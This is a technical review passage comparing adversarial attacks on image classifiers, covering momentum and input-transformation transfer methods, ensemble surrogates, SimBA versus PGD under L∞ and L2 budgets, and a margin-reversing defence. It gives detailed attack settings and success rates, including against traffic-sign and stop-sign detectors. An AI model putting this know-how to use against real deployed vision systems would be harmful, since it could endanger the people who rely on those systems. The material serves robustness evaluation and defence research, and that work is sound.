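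On the toy loss L(a, b) = a + 0.5b − 3ab, iFGSM with α = 0.5 alternates between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). MI-FGSM with μ = 1 avoids this cycle because it follows the sign of the summed normalised gradients. Its first step is the same, with a normalised gradient of (0.67, 0.33). At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient is (−0.5, −1), which normalises to (−0.33, −0.67). The sum is now (0.33, −0.33), so a keeps increasing while b decreases, and the attack moves to (1, 0). With clipping to the square, two more steps take it to the maximum at (1, −1).

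Dong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly, so errors on the original images do not inflate the results. They used ε = 16 (0–255 scale) and 10 steps. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified when Inception v3 was the surrogate. The last column gives results for an Inception-ResNet v2 trained on adversarial examples from several networks.

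| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 4.8 |
| iFGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 | 7.8 |

Momentum more than doubles iFGSM's success on all three ordinary targets without extra gradient computations, but it does little against the adversarially trained network. FGSM is ahead of iFGSM here even in absolute terms, but iFGSM did better by 3 to 5 points with Inception v4 or Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target.

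Dong and colleagues prefer the explanation that momentum carries the attack past peaks specific to the surrogate. They found that successive perturbations point in more similar directions in MI-FGSM than in iFGSM. This fits their explanation, but it fits the length explanation equally well, because steps in similar directions add up to a longer perturbation.

### Random transformations and several surrogates

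Another way to avoid fitting the surrogate too closely is to alter the image slightly before computing each gradient. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, describe three common versions:

- The diverse inputs method (DIM) enlarges the image to a random size and pads it to a fixed one. In their settings, a 299-pixel image becomes 299 to 329 pixels wide and then 330 after padding, and this happens in half of the iterations.
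- The translation-invariant method (TIM) aims for a perturbation that works on shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every shift would be slow, so it blurs a single gradient instead, which has nearly the same effect.
- The scale-invariant method (SIM) averages the gradients from several copies of the image at different scales, five in their experiments.

A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions in one network will fail on many of the altered copies, so averaging the gradient over the copies favours changes that still work on them. DIM needs one gradient per iteration, like iFGSM, but SIM with five copies needs five.

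An attacker with several surrogates can attack them all at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the networks' logits and computed the loss from the average:

z(x) = w_1z_1(x) + w_2z_2(x) + … + w_Kz_K(x)

where z_k(x) is the list of logits from network k and the weights w_k add up to 1. They took four ordinary networks, attacked three of them together and tested the examples on the fourth. The table compares this with iFGSM on the best single surrogate for each target. The figures are percentages of images misclassified by the target.

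| Target | iFGSM, best single surrogate | FGSM, three surrogates | iFGSM, three surrogates | MI-FGSM, three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 37.8 | 45.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| Inception v4 | 22.8 | 39.9 | 61.0 | 81.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 24.7 | 38.8 | 54.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 22.8 | 35.9 | 43.5 | 69.6 |

With three surrogates, iFGSM beats FGSM on every target. This is better evidence for overfitting than the photograph test. If iFGSM overfits to one network's peculiarities, extra surrogates should help, because a perturbation that raises the loss of three networks at once is less likely to be peculiar to any of them. If its only handicap were a shorter perturbation, there would be no obvious reason for extra surrogates to help it so much more than they help FGSM.

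Averaging the networks' probabilities or losses instead of their logits lowered iFGSM's success on Inception v3 from 72.1% to about 63%. The gain from using three networks requires more computation, since each iteration takes three forward and three backward passes.

Adversarial training had held up well against examples transferred from one surrogate, but using several surrogates weakens it. Dong and colleagues attacked six networks together and tested the resulting images on a seventh, an adversarially trained Inception v3. After 20 iterations, MI-FGSM fooled it on 40.3% of images, compared with 18.7% for iFGSM and 15.0% for FGSM. The same method won both the untargeted and the targeted attack tracks of a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference.

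### A 2026 benchmark with vision transformers

All of these targets are convolutional networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compare more than a hundred transfer attacks and include vision transformers among the targets. These models split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The attacks use a ResNet-50 surrogate and 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with ε = 16/255, α = 1.6/255 (0–1 scale) and 10 iterations. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified. ViT and Swin are vision transformers. The last column averages the results for the twelve targets other than the surrogate, and five of those twelve are defences.

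| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Mean of 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 28.7 |
| iFGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 33.1 |
| MI-FGSM with DIM | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 75.7 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 90.4 |

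The earlier transfer ranking of FGSM, iFGSM and MI-FGSM also holds on newer architectures. Plain iFGSM fools the surrogate almost every time but fools ViT only 7.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues' averages hide part of this weakness because they include the surrogate. FGSM leads iFGSM by 2.6 points in those averages, and by 7 points when the surrogate is excluded.

The two best attacks, MEF and OPS, take the idea of robustness to small changes much further. MEF searches for flat maxima, points where the loss stays high throughout the surrounding neighbourhood. OPS combines image transformations with random perturbations of the adversarial example. Its 90.6% on ViT shows that attacks can transfer well from convolutional networks to transformers, although simple attacks transfer poorly.

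The benchmark fixes the number of iterations at 10, but not the number of gradients. Methods that average over several neighbouring points or transformed copies compute many gradients per iteration, so part of their lead may come from extra computation. Wang and colleagues raise a related complaint, that several published attacks do no better than earlier methods that their developers had not used as baselines.

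Their success rate is also an absolute error rate, so it includes images that the target misclassifies without any attack. These images probably account for most of the apparent success against the adversarially trained defence in the benchmark, where FGSM scores 40.0%, iFGSM 39.7% and MI-FGSM 40.6%. Attacks of such different strength would be unlikely to score so similarly unless the network already misclassified most of the images counted as successes.

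### Do more iterations help or hurt?

If iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate model, they should transfer worse the longer they run. Dong and colleagues found that iFGSM's transfer success fell between 1 and 10 iterations, while MI-FGSM's held steady. *LGV* (2022), however, reports that transfer from an ordinary surrogate peaked at around 50 iFGSM iterations for all eight targets.

The step size may explain some of the disagreement. If α = ε/T, going from 1 iteration to 10 replaces one full-length step with ten short ones that partly cancel, so the perturbation gets shorter. If α stays fixed, extra iterations let more pixel values change by the full ε. Tests that vary the number of iterations are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether α changed too.

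For targeted attacks, stopping early is the more serious mistake. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a team ran 10-iteration targeted attacks on single networks, and almost none of the examples produced the intended class on another network. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argue that the difficulty of targeted transfer had been exaggerated because researchers stopped before the attacks converged. They found that simple attacks, which require no additional model training, transfer surprisingly well when run for longer.

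Their other change was to the loss. Instead of the cross-entropy for the target class t, the attacker minimises

L = −z_t

which simply raises the target's logit. The gradient of the cross-entropy fades as the surrogate becomes confident in class t, but the logit loss doesn't have this problem, so the attack can keep pushing towards class t long after the surrogate has accepted it.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows that running an attack for more iterations can raise its targeted success rate on other models. It combined the logit loss with momentum, DIM and TIM, and in one test targeted success rose from 31.4% at 20 iterations to 64.0% at 100 and 71.8% at 300. The gains were far smaller in other tests, including one where success rose from 0.3% to 1.3%.

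Running iFGSM for more iterations is not enough to make targeted attacks transfer well. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested targeted attacks with the logit loss from a ResNet-50 to an Inception v3. Plain iFGSM's success rate never exceeded 0.2%, whether it ran for 10 iterations or 400. With DIM, the rate was 0.2% after 10 iterations and 1.5% after 400. With Admix, which blends in parts of other images, it rose from 1.4% to 5.8%, and adding a search for flat maxima brought it to 19.6%. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) credits the success of long targeted runs to combining iFGSM with simple transfer methods.

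The benefit extends to face recognition, where *Face-Off* (2020) found that an attack by Carlini and Wagner transferred better after 800 iterations than after 100. Suya and colleagues found that most of their targeted attacks improved when run for 100 iterations instead of 40, and they recommend continuing until the success rate levels off. An attacker cannot measure the success rate on the real target without querying it, so they would have to tune the number of iterations on spare networks of their own.

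### SimBA's examples

Measurements of whether SimBA's examples transfer are hard to find. Guo and colleagues measured the attack's success on the network it queried. The attack's design gives little reason to expect its examples to fool another network.

SimBA keeps a step because it lowered the true class's probability on one particular network. To see what the same step does elsewhere, let u be the slope of that probability along a random direction and u′ the slope for a second network. SimBA moves against the sign of u. If the two slopes are roughly normally distributed with correlation ρ, and s′ is the standard deviation of u′, the average change on the second network is

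−η · ρ · s′ · √(2/π)

On the attacked network, ρ is 1. If both networks have slopes of similar size, each step lowers the second network's probability by only ρ times as much as the attacked network's. Mądry and colleagues found that the gradients of two independently trained MNIST networks were somewhat correlated, so ρ should be above zero but well below 1. If ρ were 0.1, for illustration, a SimBA attack that lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.4 on the network it queries would lower it from 0.9 to about 0.85 on the other.

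Gradient attacks and SimBA lose a similar fraction of their effect on another network, but gradient attacks have a much larger effect to begin with. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. In plots by Mądry and colleagues, its loss on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks reaches several tens, while any loss above 2.30 guarantees a mistake. Even a small part of that increase can fool a second network. SimBA stops as soon as the label changes, so its examples lie just beyond the decision boundary of the network it queried, and a second network's boundary is unlikely to be in exactly the same place.

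Results for a gradient attack suggest that the margin between the logits affects transfer. Mądry and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with examples made on an independent copy. The network kept 78.7% accuracy against examples made with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 64.2% against ordinary PGD, although the two losses are about equally strong in direct attacks. An attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss can stop increasing the margin once it reaches a chosen value, which may be why its examples transferred less well. On MNIST, a version with a large margin transferred slightly better than the standard one, leaving 96.4% accuracy instead of 97.0%.

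An attacker could keep running SimBA after the label first changes to move the image further past the decision boundary, but this would take more queries. Low-frequency directions might also help if different networks respond similarly to broad patterns, but this is a guess. A fair test would compare SimBA's examples with random noise of the same L2 norm on a second network, since some images are so close to a boundary that any small change can alter their label.

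There may be few measurements because few attackers would need SimBA's examples to transfer. An attacker who has a surrogate can compute its gradients, so they have no reason to search by trial and error. If they run SimBA on the target itself and it succeeds, they don't need the image to fool another network. Transfer would matter if the target's owner replaced the network after the attack, or if the attacker wanted to reuse the image against a second service.

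## Gradient attacks and SimBA side by side: cost, perturbation size and success

Papers on iFGSM and PGD usually report the accuracy a network keeps under a fixed L∞ budget. For SimBA, Guo and colleagues report the success rate, the average number of queries and the average L2 norm of the perturbation. Comparing these figures directly can easily lead to wrong conclusions, including about the size of the perturbation.

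### Converting between L∞ and L2

For any perturbation δ of n pixel values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

A perturbation's L2 norm equals its L∞ norm when only one value changes, and is √n times as large when all n values change by the same amount. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. An FGSM perturbation has almost exactly this ratio of L2 to L∞ norm, while an average single-pixel SimBA perturbation has a ratio of about 20.

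| Perturbation of a 224 × 224 image | L∞ norm (0–255 scale) | L2 norm (0–1 scale) | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 8 | 12.2 | 150,528 |
| Every value moves by 2.6/255 | 2.6 | 3.98 | 150,528 |
| Average SimBA run, η = 0.2 | 51 | 3.98 | about 400 |
| Average SimBA-DCT run, η = 0.2 | about 10 | 3.06 | nearly all |

The perturbation in the first row is three times as large as SimBA's in L2, but SimBA's is more than six times as large in L∞, so which attack makes the smaller change depends on the norm. The L∞ figure for SimBA-DCT is a rough estimate that assumes the signs of the accepted waves are unrelated, so that the waves partly cancel at most pixels.

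Even SimBA's first single-pixel step exceeds an L∞ budget of 8/255. To stay within it, the attacker would have to lower η to 0.031. If the fall in probability stays proportional to η, SimBA would then need about 6.4 times as many steps, or roughly 2,500 accepted steps and 10,600 queries. The final L2 norm would be only about 1.6. These figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that SimBA would need far more queries than its published count under the budget that PGD papers use.

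### SimBA as an unfinished gradient-sign step

SimBA and FGSM are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. The link is a calculation from the two update rules, not a result taken from a paper. Suppose that the true class's probability were exactly linear in the pixel values:

p_y(x + δ) = p_y(x) + u_1δ_1 + u_2δ_2 + … + u_nδ_n

Here u_i is the slope of the probability with respect to pixel value i. When SimBA adds η to that value, the probability changes by ηu_i, whatever SimBA has done to the other values. If u_i is negative, SimBA keeps the step. If u_i is positive, it rejects the step and subtracts η instead. If u_i is zero, it rejects both. Once SimBA has tried every pixel value,

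δ_i = −η · sign(u_i)

The gradient of the loss has the opposite sign to u_i, so this perturbation is η · sign(∇L(x, y)), which is the FGSM perturbation with ε = η.

At about 1.5 queries per value, SimBA needs about 226,000 queries to perturb every value in a 224 × 224 RGB image. FGSM produces the same perturbation from a single gradient.

The result holds if the probability always rises or always falls as a linear score increases, even if the probability itself isn't linear, because the right sign for each pixel then doesn't depend on the other pixels. Logistic regression meets this condition. On Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, with 784 values per image, SimBA with η = 0.25 would reproduce the FGSM images in about 1,200 queries if it kept going after the label changed.

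Deep networks meet the condition only roughly. Guo and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and found that in 27% of single-pixel directions, neither a positive nor a negative step lowered the probability. In a linear model, this would happen only where the slope is zero. The order of the steps can also matter, as it did on the toy loss.

### How much of the gradient does SimBA capture?

SimBA normally stops long before it has tried every value. To see how much it loses by stopping early, we can compare T accepted steps with a single step of the same L2 norm straight down the gradient of p_y. We assume that the slopes u_i behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

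The average size of a slope is then s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. After T steps, SimBA has lowered the probability by about Tηs√(2/π), and its perturbation has norm η√T. The gradient has length s√n, so a step of norm η√T along it lowers the probability by η√T · s√n. Dividing the first fall by the second gives

√(2T / (πn))

If SimBA tries every value, T = n and the ratio is 80%. FGSM also gains 80% of what the best step of the same L2 norm would gain. An average untargeted ImageNet run takes about 396 steps, which gives a ratio of only 4%. The ratio is higher for small images: on CIFAR-10, SimBA's average norm of 2.04 corresponds to about 104 steps among 3,072 values, which gives 15%.

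The same calculation shows why low-frequency directions help. If SimBA-DCT draws from m low-frequency directions that contain a share f of the gradient's squared length, the ratio becomes √(2Tf / (πm)). With T = 234 accepted steps and m = 2,352 directions, the ratio is about 3% if the gradient is spread evenly over all frequencies, and 8% if a tenth of its squared length lies in those directions.

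If SimBA wastes 96% of its perturbation, why do so few queries suffice? The loss of an undefended network is so steep that the remaining 4% is enough. Let r be the distance from the image to the decision boundary along the gradient. Setting the two falls equal gives the number of steps SimBA needs:

T = (r/η) · √(πn/2)

For η = 0.2 and a 224 × 224 image, 396 steps correspond to a gradient step of length 0.16, which changes a typical pixel value by about a tenth of one level on the 0–255 scale.

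The formula also predicts that if a defence moves the boundary to ten times its original distance, SimBA will need ten times as many steps, and its perturbation will grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A gradient attack will need a perturbation ten times as large, but not necessarily more steps.

One measured comparison suggests that the gap between SimBA and a gradient attack is smaller than 25-fold. In Guo, Frank and Weinberger's low-frequency experiments, the unrestricted gradient attack on a ResNet-50 had a mean squared change of 0.0000278, which corresponds to an L2 norm of about 2.0, half of SimBA's average. This comparison is loose, because a gradient attack that aims at a particular class or continues past the boundary needs a larger perturbation than the smallest one that crosses the boundary. Still, the 4% figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

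### How much computation each attack takes

We can compare PGD's gradient steps with SimBA's queries by measuring both in forward passes. In training, a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, because each layer needs derivatives for both its weights and its inputs, and each set takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass. An attacker needs only the derivatives for the inputs, so efficient attack code can bring the backward pass closer to the equivalent of one forward pass.

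| Attack on one ImageNet image | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2–3 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 20 | 40–60 |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 starts | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000–6,000 |
| SimBA-DCT, average untargeted run | 1,283 | 0 | 1,283 |
| SimBA, average untargeted run | 1,665 | 0 | 1,665 |
| SimBA, every pixel value once | about 226,000 | 0 | about 226,000 |

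An average SimBA run takes roughly 28 to 42 times as much computation as 20 steps of PGD. A thorough PGD evaluation with restarts takes more than either. However, the two attacks have different perturbation budgets, and PGD usually runs all its steps even if the first one succeeds.

This comparison matters little to an outside attacker, who cannot run a backward pass without the model's weights. Each query also brings network delay and a risk of detection. SimBA needs each reply before it can choose the next image, so at a tenth of a second per reply, 1,665 queries take almost three minutes. The model's owner can run either attack, and PGD requires less computation as a first test.

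### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A few studies have run both kinds of attack on the same models. In *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024) compared networks that learn a curve for each connection, instead of a single weight, with ordinary networks of similar size. PGD used a step size of 0.01 (0–1 scale), with 40 steps at ε = 32/255 on greyscale images and 30 steps at ε = 8/255 on colour images. In both cases, the steps are enough to cross the whole perturbation budget from any starting point.

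SimBA used cosine directions and ran for at most 5,000 iterations on greyscale images and 3,000 on colour images. The next table gives the range of accuracies, in percent, across six convolutional networks for each dataset, three of each kind. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Clean | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2–99.6 | 0.0–31.3 | 2.4–41.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.0–82.8 | 0.0 | 2.3–4.5 |
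| SVHN | 90.7–94.4 | 0.0–0.1 | 5.2–16.4 |
| ImageNet subset | 72.8–79.8 | 0.0–0.8 | 37.2–74.6 |

PGD left lower accuracy than SimBA on every one of these networks. The gap was also wide on large fully connected Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, where PGD left 1.6% accuracy on MNIST and SimBA left 38.8%. SimBA did slightly better on a few small fully connected networks, in one case leaving 0.19% accuracy against PGD's 0.52%. But Alter and colleagues ran PGD on the full test sets and SimBA on only 1,000 random images, so this gap amounts to about three of those 1,000 images.

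SimBA's weakness on ImageNet probably comes largely from its settings. The paper states no separate limit on SimBA's total perturbation and describes ε as controlling its step size. If that means η = 8/255, then 3,000 accepted steps give an L2 norm of at most 1.72. This is nearly the 1.74 that PGD can reach on a CIFAR-10 image, but only a seventh of what PGD can reach on a 224 × 224 image.

The results for different image sizes fit this explanation. Because of memory limits, the small networks received images 224 pixels wide, the medium ones 160 and the large ones 112. SimBA lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points at 224 pixels, about 14 at 160 and 26 to 36 at 112. By the earlier calculation, SimBA should gain half as much on an image twice as wide if η, the number of steps and the length of the gradient stay the same. But the networks also differ in size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the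 effect of image size.

### Traffic signs, stop signs and segmentation

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, Kumar, Vishnu and colleagues (2021) attacked a small convolutional network that sorts German traffic signs into 43 classes. They ran PGD on a second small network, the surrogate, and used the resulting images to attack the target, while SimBA queried the target directly. The target classified 96% of clean images correctly and the surrogate 94%.

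PGD had the highest success rate at small step sizes and the lowest at large ones. Its success rate changed little with more iterations, whereas SimBA's kept rising. Kumar and colleagues plot these results against iterations, but an iteration is a gradient step on the surrogate for PGD and one or two queries to the target for SimBA. Their epsilon is the step size, not a perturbation limit shared by both attacks, and they report neither norms nor query counts. The study shows that either attack can work on small networks, but it does not show which is more efficient.

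They also changed SimBA to raise the probability of the most likely wrong class instead of lowering that of the true class, and this version converged faster. The speedup is plausible because lowering the true class's probability can spread the difference over many wrong classes, so that none overtakes the true class soon. However, they did not report perturbation norms for this version either.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested Auto-PGD and SimBA on YOLOv8, an object detector, whose only task was to find stop signs. It measured mAP50, a detection score that counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The score was 95.1% under Auto-PGD, 72.7% under FGSM and 70.5% under random Gaussian noise.

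An iterative attack that does so much worse than random noise is almost certainly using a smaller budget, a poor loss or faulty settings. On a second task, predicting the distance to the car ahead, Auto-PGD did far more damage than FGSM, with average errors at close range of 34 metres and 18 metres respectively. The study gives no budgets or query counts, so we cannot use its results for stop signs or defended detectors to rank the attacks. After retraining that taught the detector to treat altered copies of an image alike, scores ranged from 91% to 99% under Auto-PGD and from 92% to 99% under SimBA.

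Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, attacked a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, rather than a classifier. They chose 100 photographs that each showed one person and tried to invert the model's mask. Their gradient attack was a form of iFGSM with a step of 1 on the 0–255 scale. They measured success by the overlap between the masks before and after the attack, divided by their combined area, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

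| Attack | Mask overlap (%) | Mean squared change (0–255 scale) | L∞ norm (0–255 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFGSM variant | 1.4 | 13 | 11.6 |
| SimBA | 67.0 | 2,927 | 226.4 |

SimBA failed on most of the mask, even with a perturbation about 15 times as large in L2 norm. This is probably partly because inverting a mask requires changing the model's output at a great many pixels at once, whereas a classifier's label can change when one probability falls. SimBA has only one overall score for checking whether a step helped.

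The perturbation sizes in this study also need checking. A transfer attack in the same experiment had a mean squared change of 29,549, or a typical change of 172 per pixel value, yet the mask kept 96% of its overlap. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by much less than 172, so it is hard to see how the person could still have been visible. A scaling error may have affected SimBA's figure too. Jankowski and colleagues set no common budget, so the result shows that SimBA performed badly with their settings but does not show how it would perform at a fixed norm.

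### SimBA on adversarially trained networks

Guo and colleagues tested only ordinary networks, and they left open whether existing defences would stop an attacker who queries the model. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) tested this by running SimBA and Square Attack under the same L∞ budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and recording the percentage of images still classified correctly after 100 and 2,500 queries. WideResNet and ResNeXt are variants of ResNet.

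| Network | Training | Clean | SimBA, 100 queries | SimBA, 2,500 queries | Square Attack, 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | ordinary | 94.8 | 53.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | adversarial | 87.0 | 84.2 | 75.9 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | ordinary | 77.1 | 71.8 | 20.9 | 9.3 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | adversarial | 66.3 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 51.1 |
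| ImageNet, ResNeXt-101 | ordinary | 78.2 | 70.9 | 24.6 | 11.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt-101 | adversarial | 63.9 | 59.4 | 57.5 | 51.5 |

With 2,500 queries, SimBA lowers accuracy by 91 points on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network but by only 11 on the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, accuracy drops by 54 to 56 points for ordinary networks and 6 to 19 for the others. The distance formula predicts this difference, because adversarial training makes the loss less steep and SimBA, which captures only a small part of the slope, runs out of queries.

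The 75.9% overstates the network's robustness, since Square Attack lowers its accuracy to 67.4%. The best of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's catalogue keeps 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The study took its networks from public collections that include the same leaderboard, so a gradient attack would very probably leave this one well below 75.9%.

Under an L∞ budget, single-pixel SimBA with η = ε makes the same change as FGSM to each value it has tried and leaves the rest unchanged. If the probability were linear, SimBA would therefore achieve T/n of FGSM's gain after trying T of the n values. At 1.5 queries per value, 2,500 queries cover about 1,700 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (54%), but only 1.1% of the values in an ImageNet image. Single-pixel changes could hardly have brought an ordinary ImageNet network down to 21%, so the study probably used cosine patterns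 or other directions that change many pixels at once.

Alter and colleagues provide this report's only direct comparison of SimBA and PGD on adversarially trained networks. They trained each network against PGD and attacked it with the settings described earlier. KMNIST is a dataset of greyscale handwritten characters. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | PGD | SimBA | Square Attack |
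|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNIST | Kolmogorov–Arnold, small | 79.2 | 62.1 | 54.2 | 55.8 |
| KMNIST | Kolmogorov–Arnold, medium | 89.0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| KMNIST | Kolmogorov–Arnold, large | 74.9 | 57.8 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| KMNIST | ordinary, small | 85.6 | 49.1 | 47.4 | 53.0 |
| KMNIST | ordinary, medium | 95.2 | 66.0 | 63.7 | 70.6 |
| KMNIST | ordinary, large | 74.1 | 41.9 | 40.9 | 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Kolmogorov–Arnold, small | 64.3 | 31.3 | 35.6 | 50.2 |
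| CIFAR-10 | Kolmogorov–Arnold, medium | 65.8 | 34.6 | 39.6 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Kolmogorov–Arnold, large | 66.6 | 35.6 | 40.6 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary, small | 66.0 | 23.7 | 26.9 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary, medium | 66.3 | 21.5 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary, large | 66.4 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 45.2 |

PGD is stronger than SimBA on all six CIFAR-10 networks, by 3 to 6 points, while SimBA is stronger on all six KMNIST networks. SimBA leads by only 1 to 2 points on the ordinary KMNIST networks, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 images. On the small and large Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, it leads by 6 to 8 points, which is too much to attribute to chance.

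Gradient masking may explain part of that lead. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and stays within the L∞ budget, also lowers accuracy more than PGD does on the three KMNIST Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, but less on the three ordinary networks.

SimBA's strength on CIFAR-10 is more likely due to unequal perturbation budgets. Networks keep 11 to 20 points less accuracy under SimBA than under Square Attack, but Square Attack was clearly stronger on CIFAR-10 when *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* held both to the same L∞ limit. SimBA's cosine steps can together change individual pixels by more than 8/255, and a network trained against L∞ perturbations of 8/255 has no particular protection against larger changes. The close results for SimBA and PGD are therefore weak evidence that the two attacks are equally strong on robust networks.

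### A defence that stops SimBA but not PGD

A network can resist SimBA without being robust. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* proposes a defence that changes the scores the network returns but not the network itself. It alters the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. In the simplest version, the service divides possible margins into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order within each interval, so it reports a margin *m* between 0 and 6 as 6 − *m*.

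Suppose SimBA tries a step that lowers the true margin from 5 to 4. The service reports a rise from 1 to 2, so SimBA discards the step and keeps steps that move the image away from the boundary. The reported margin always has the same sign as the true one, so the predicted label never changes. The service then adjusts the logits to keep the reported confidence close to a calibrated value.

With this defence, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network keeps 83.4% accuracy after 2,500 SimBA queries, compared with 4.0% without it, and loses no accuracy on clean images. According to the paper, the method does not improve worst-case robustness. An attacker with the weights can ignore the altered scores and run PGD on the original logits. An attacker without them might guess how the defence works and reverse the comparison, so the paper also offers a smoother version that is harder to guess. High accuracy under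 SimBA may therefore reflect misleading scores rather than a robust model.

### What a fair comparison needs

The nearest thing to a like-for-like test is the one by Andriushchenko and colleagues on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where SimBA did slightly worse than a single PGD run at equal L2 budgets. But that network masks its gradients, so the result says little about others. A better test would meet these conditions:

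- Both attacks use the same network, the same correctly classified images and the same goal, either untargeted or with the same target class for each image.
- Both keep to the same budget in the same norm, which the experimenter has to impose on SimBA.
- Each attack has a step size suited to the budget. Under an L2 budget ε, SimBA's total gain is proportional to ε²/η in the linear approximation. Halving η therefore doubles the gain, as long as the query limit allows four times as many steps.
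- Each attack can use its full budget. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* did this for a transfer attack by running it until the perturbation reached the limit, and counted any attack that failed within the budget as a failure.
- The results give forward passes, backward passes and queries to the target separately, and include the cost of failed runs.
- The networks include ordinary and adversarially trained ones, and at least one attack with a different loss or no gradients checks for masking.
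- The paper publishes its code and settings. Durgule notes that robustness results are particularly sensitive to both.

Plots of accuracy against ε at a fixed amount of computation, and of accuracy against computation at a fixed ε, would be more useful than averages. They would show where SimBA starts to fail and how much computation PGD needs to lower accuracy as much as SimBA does.
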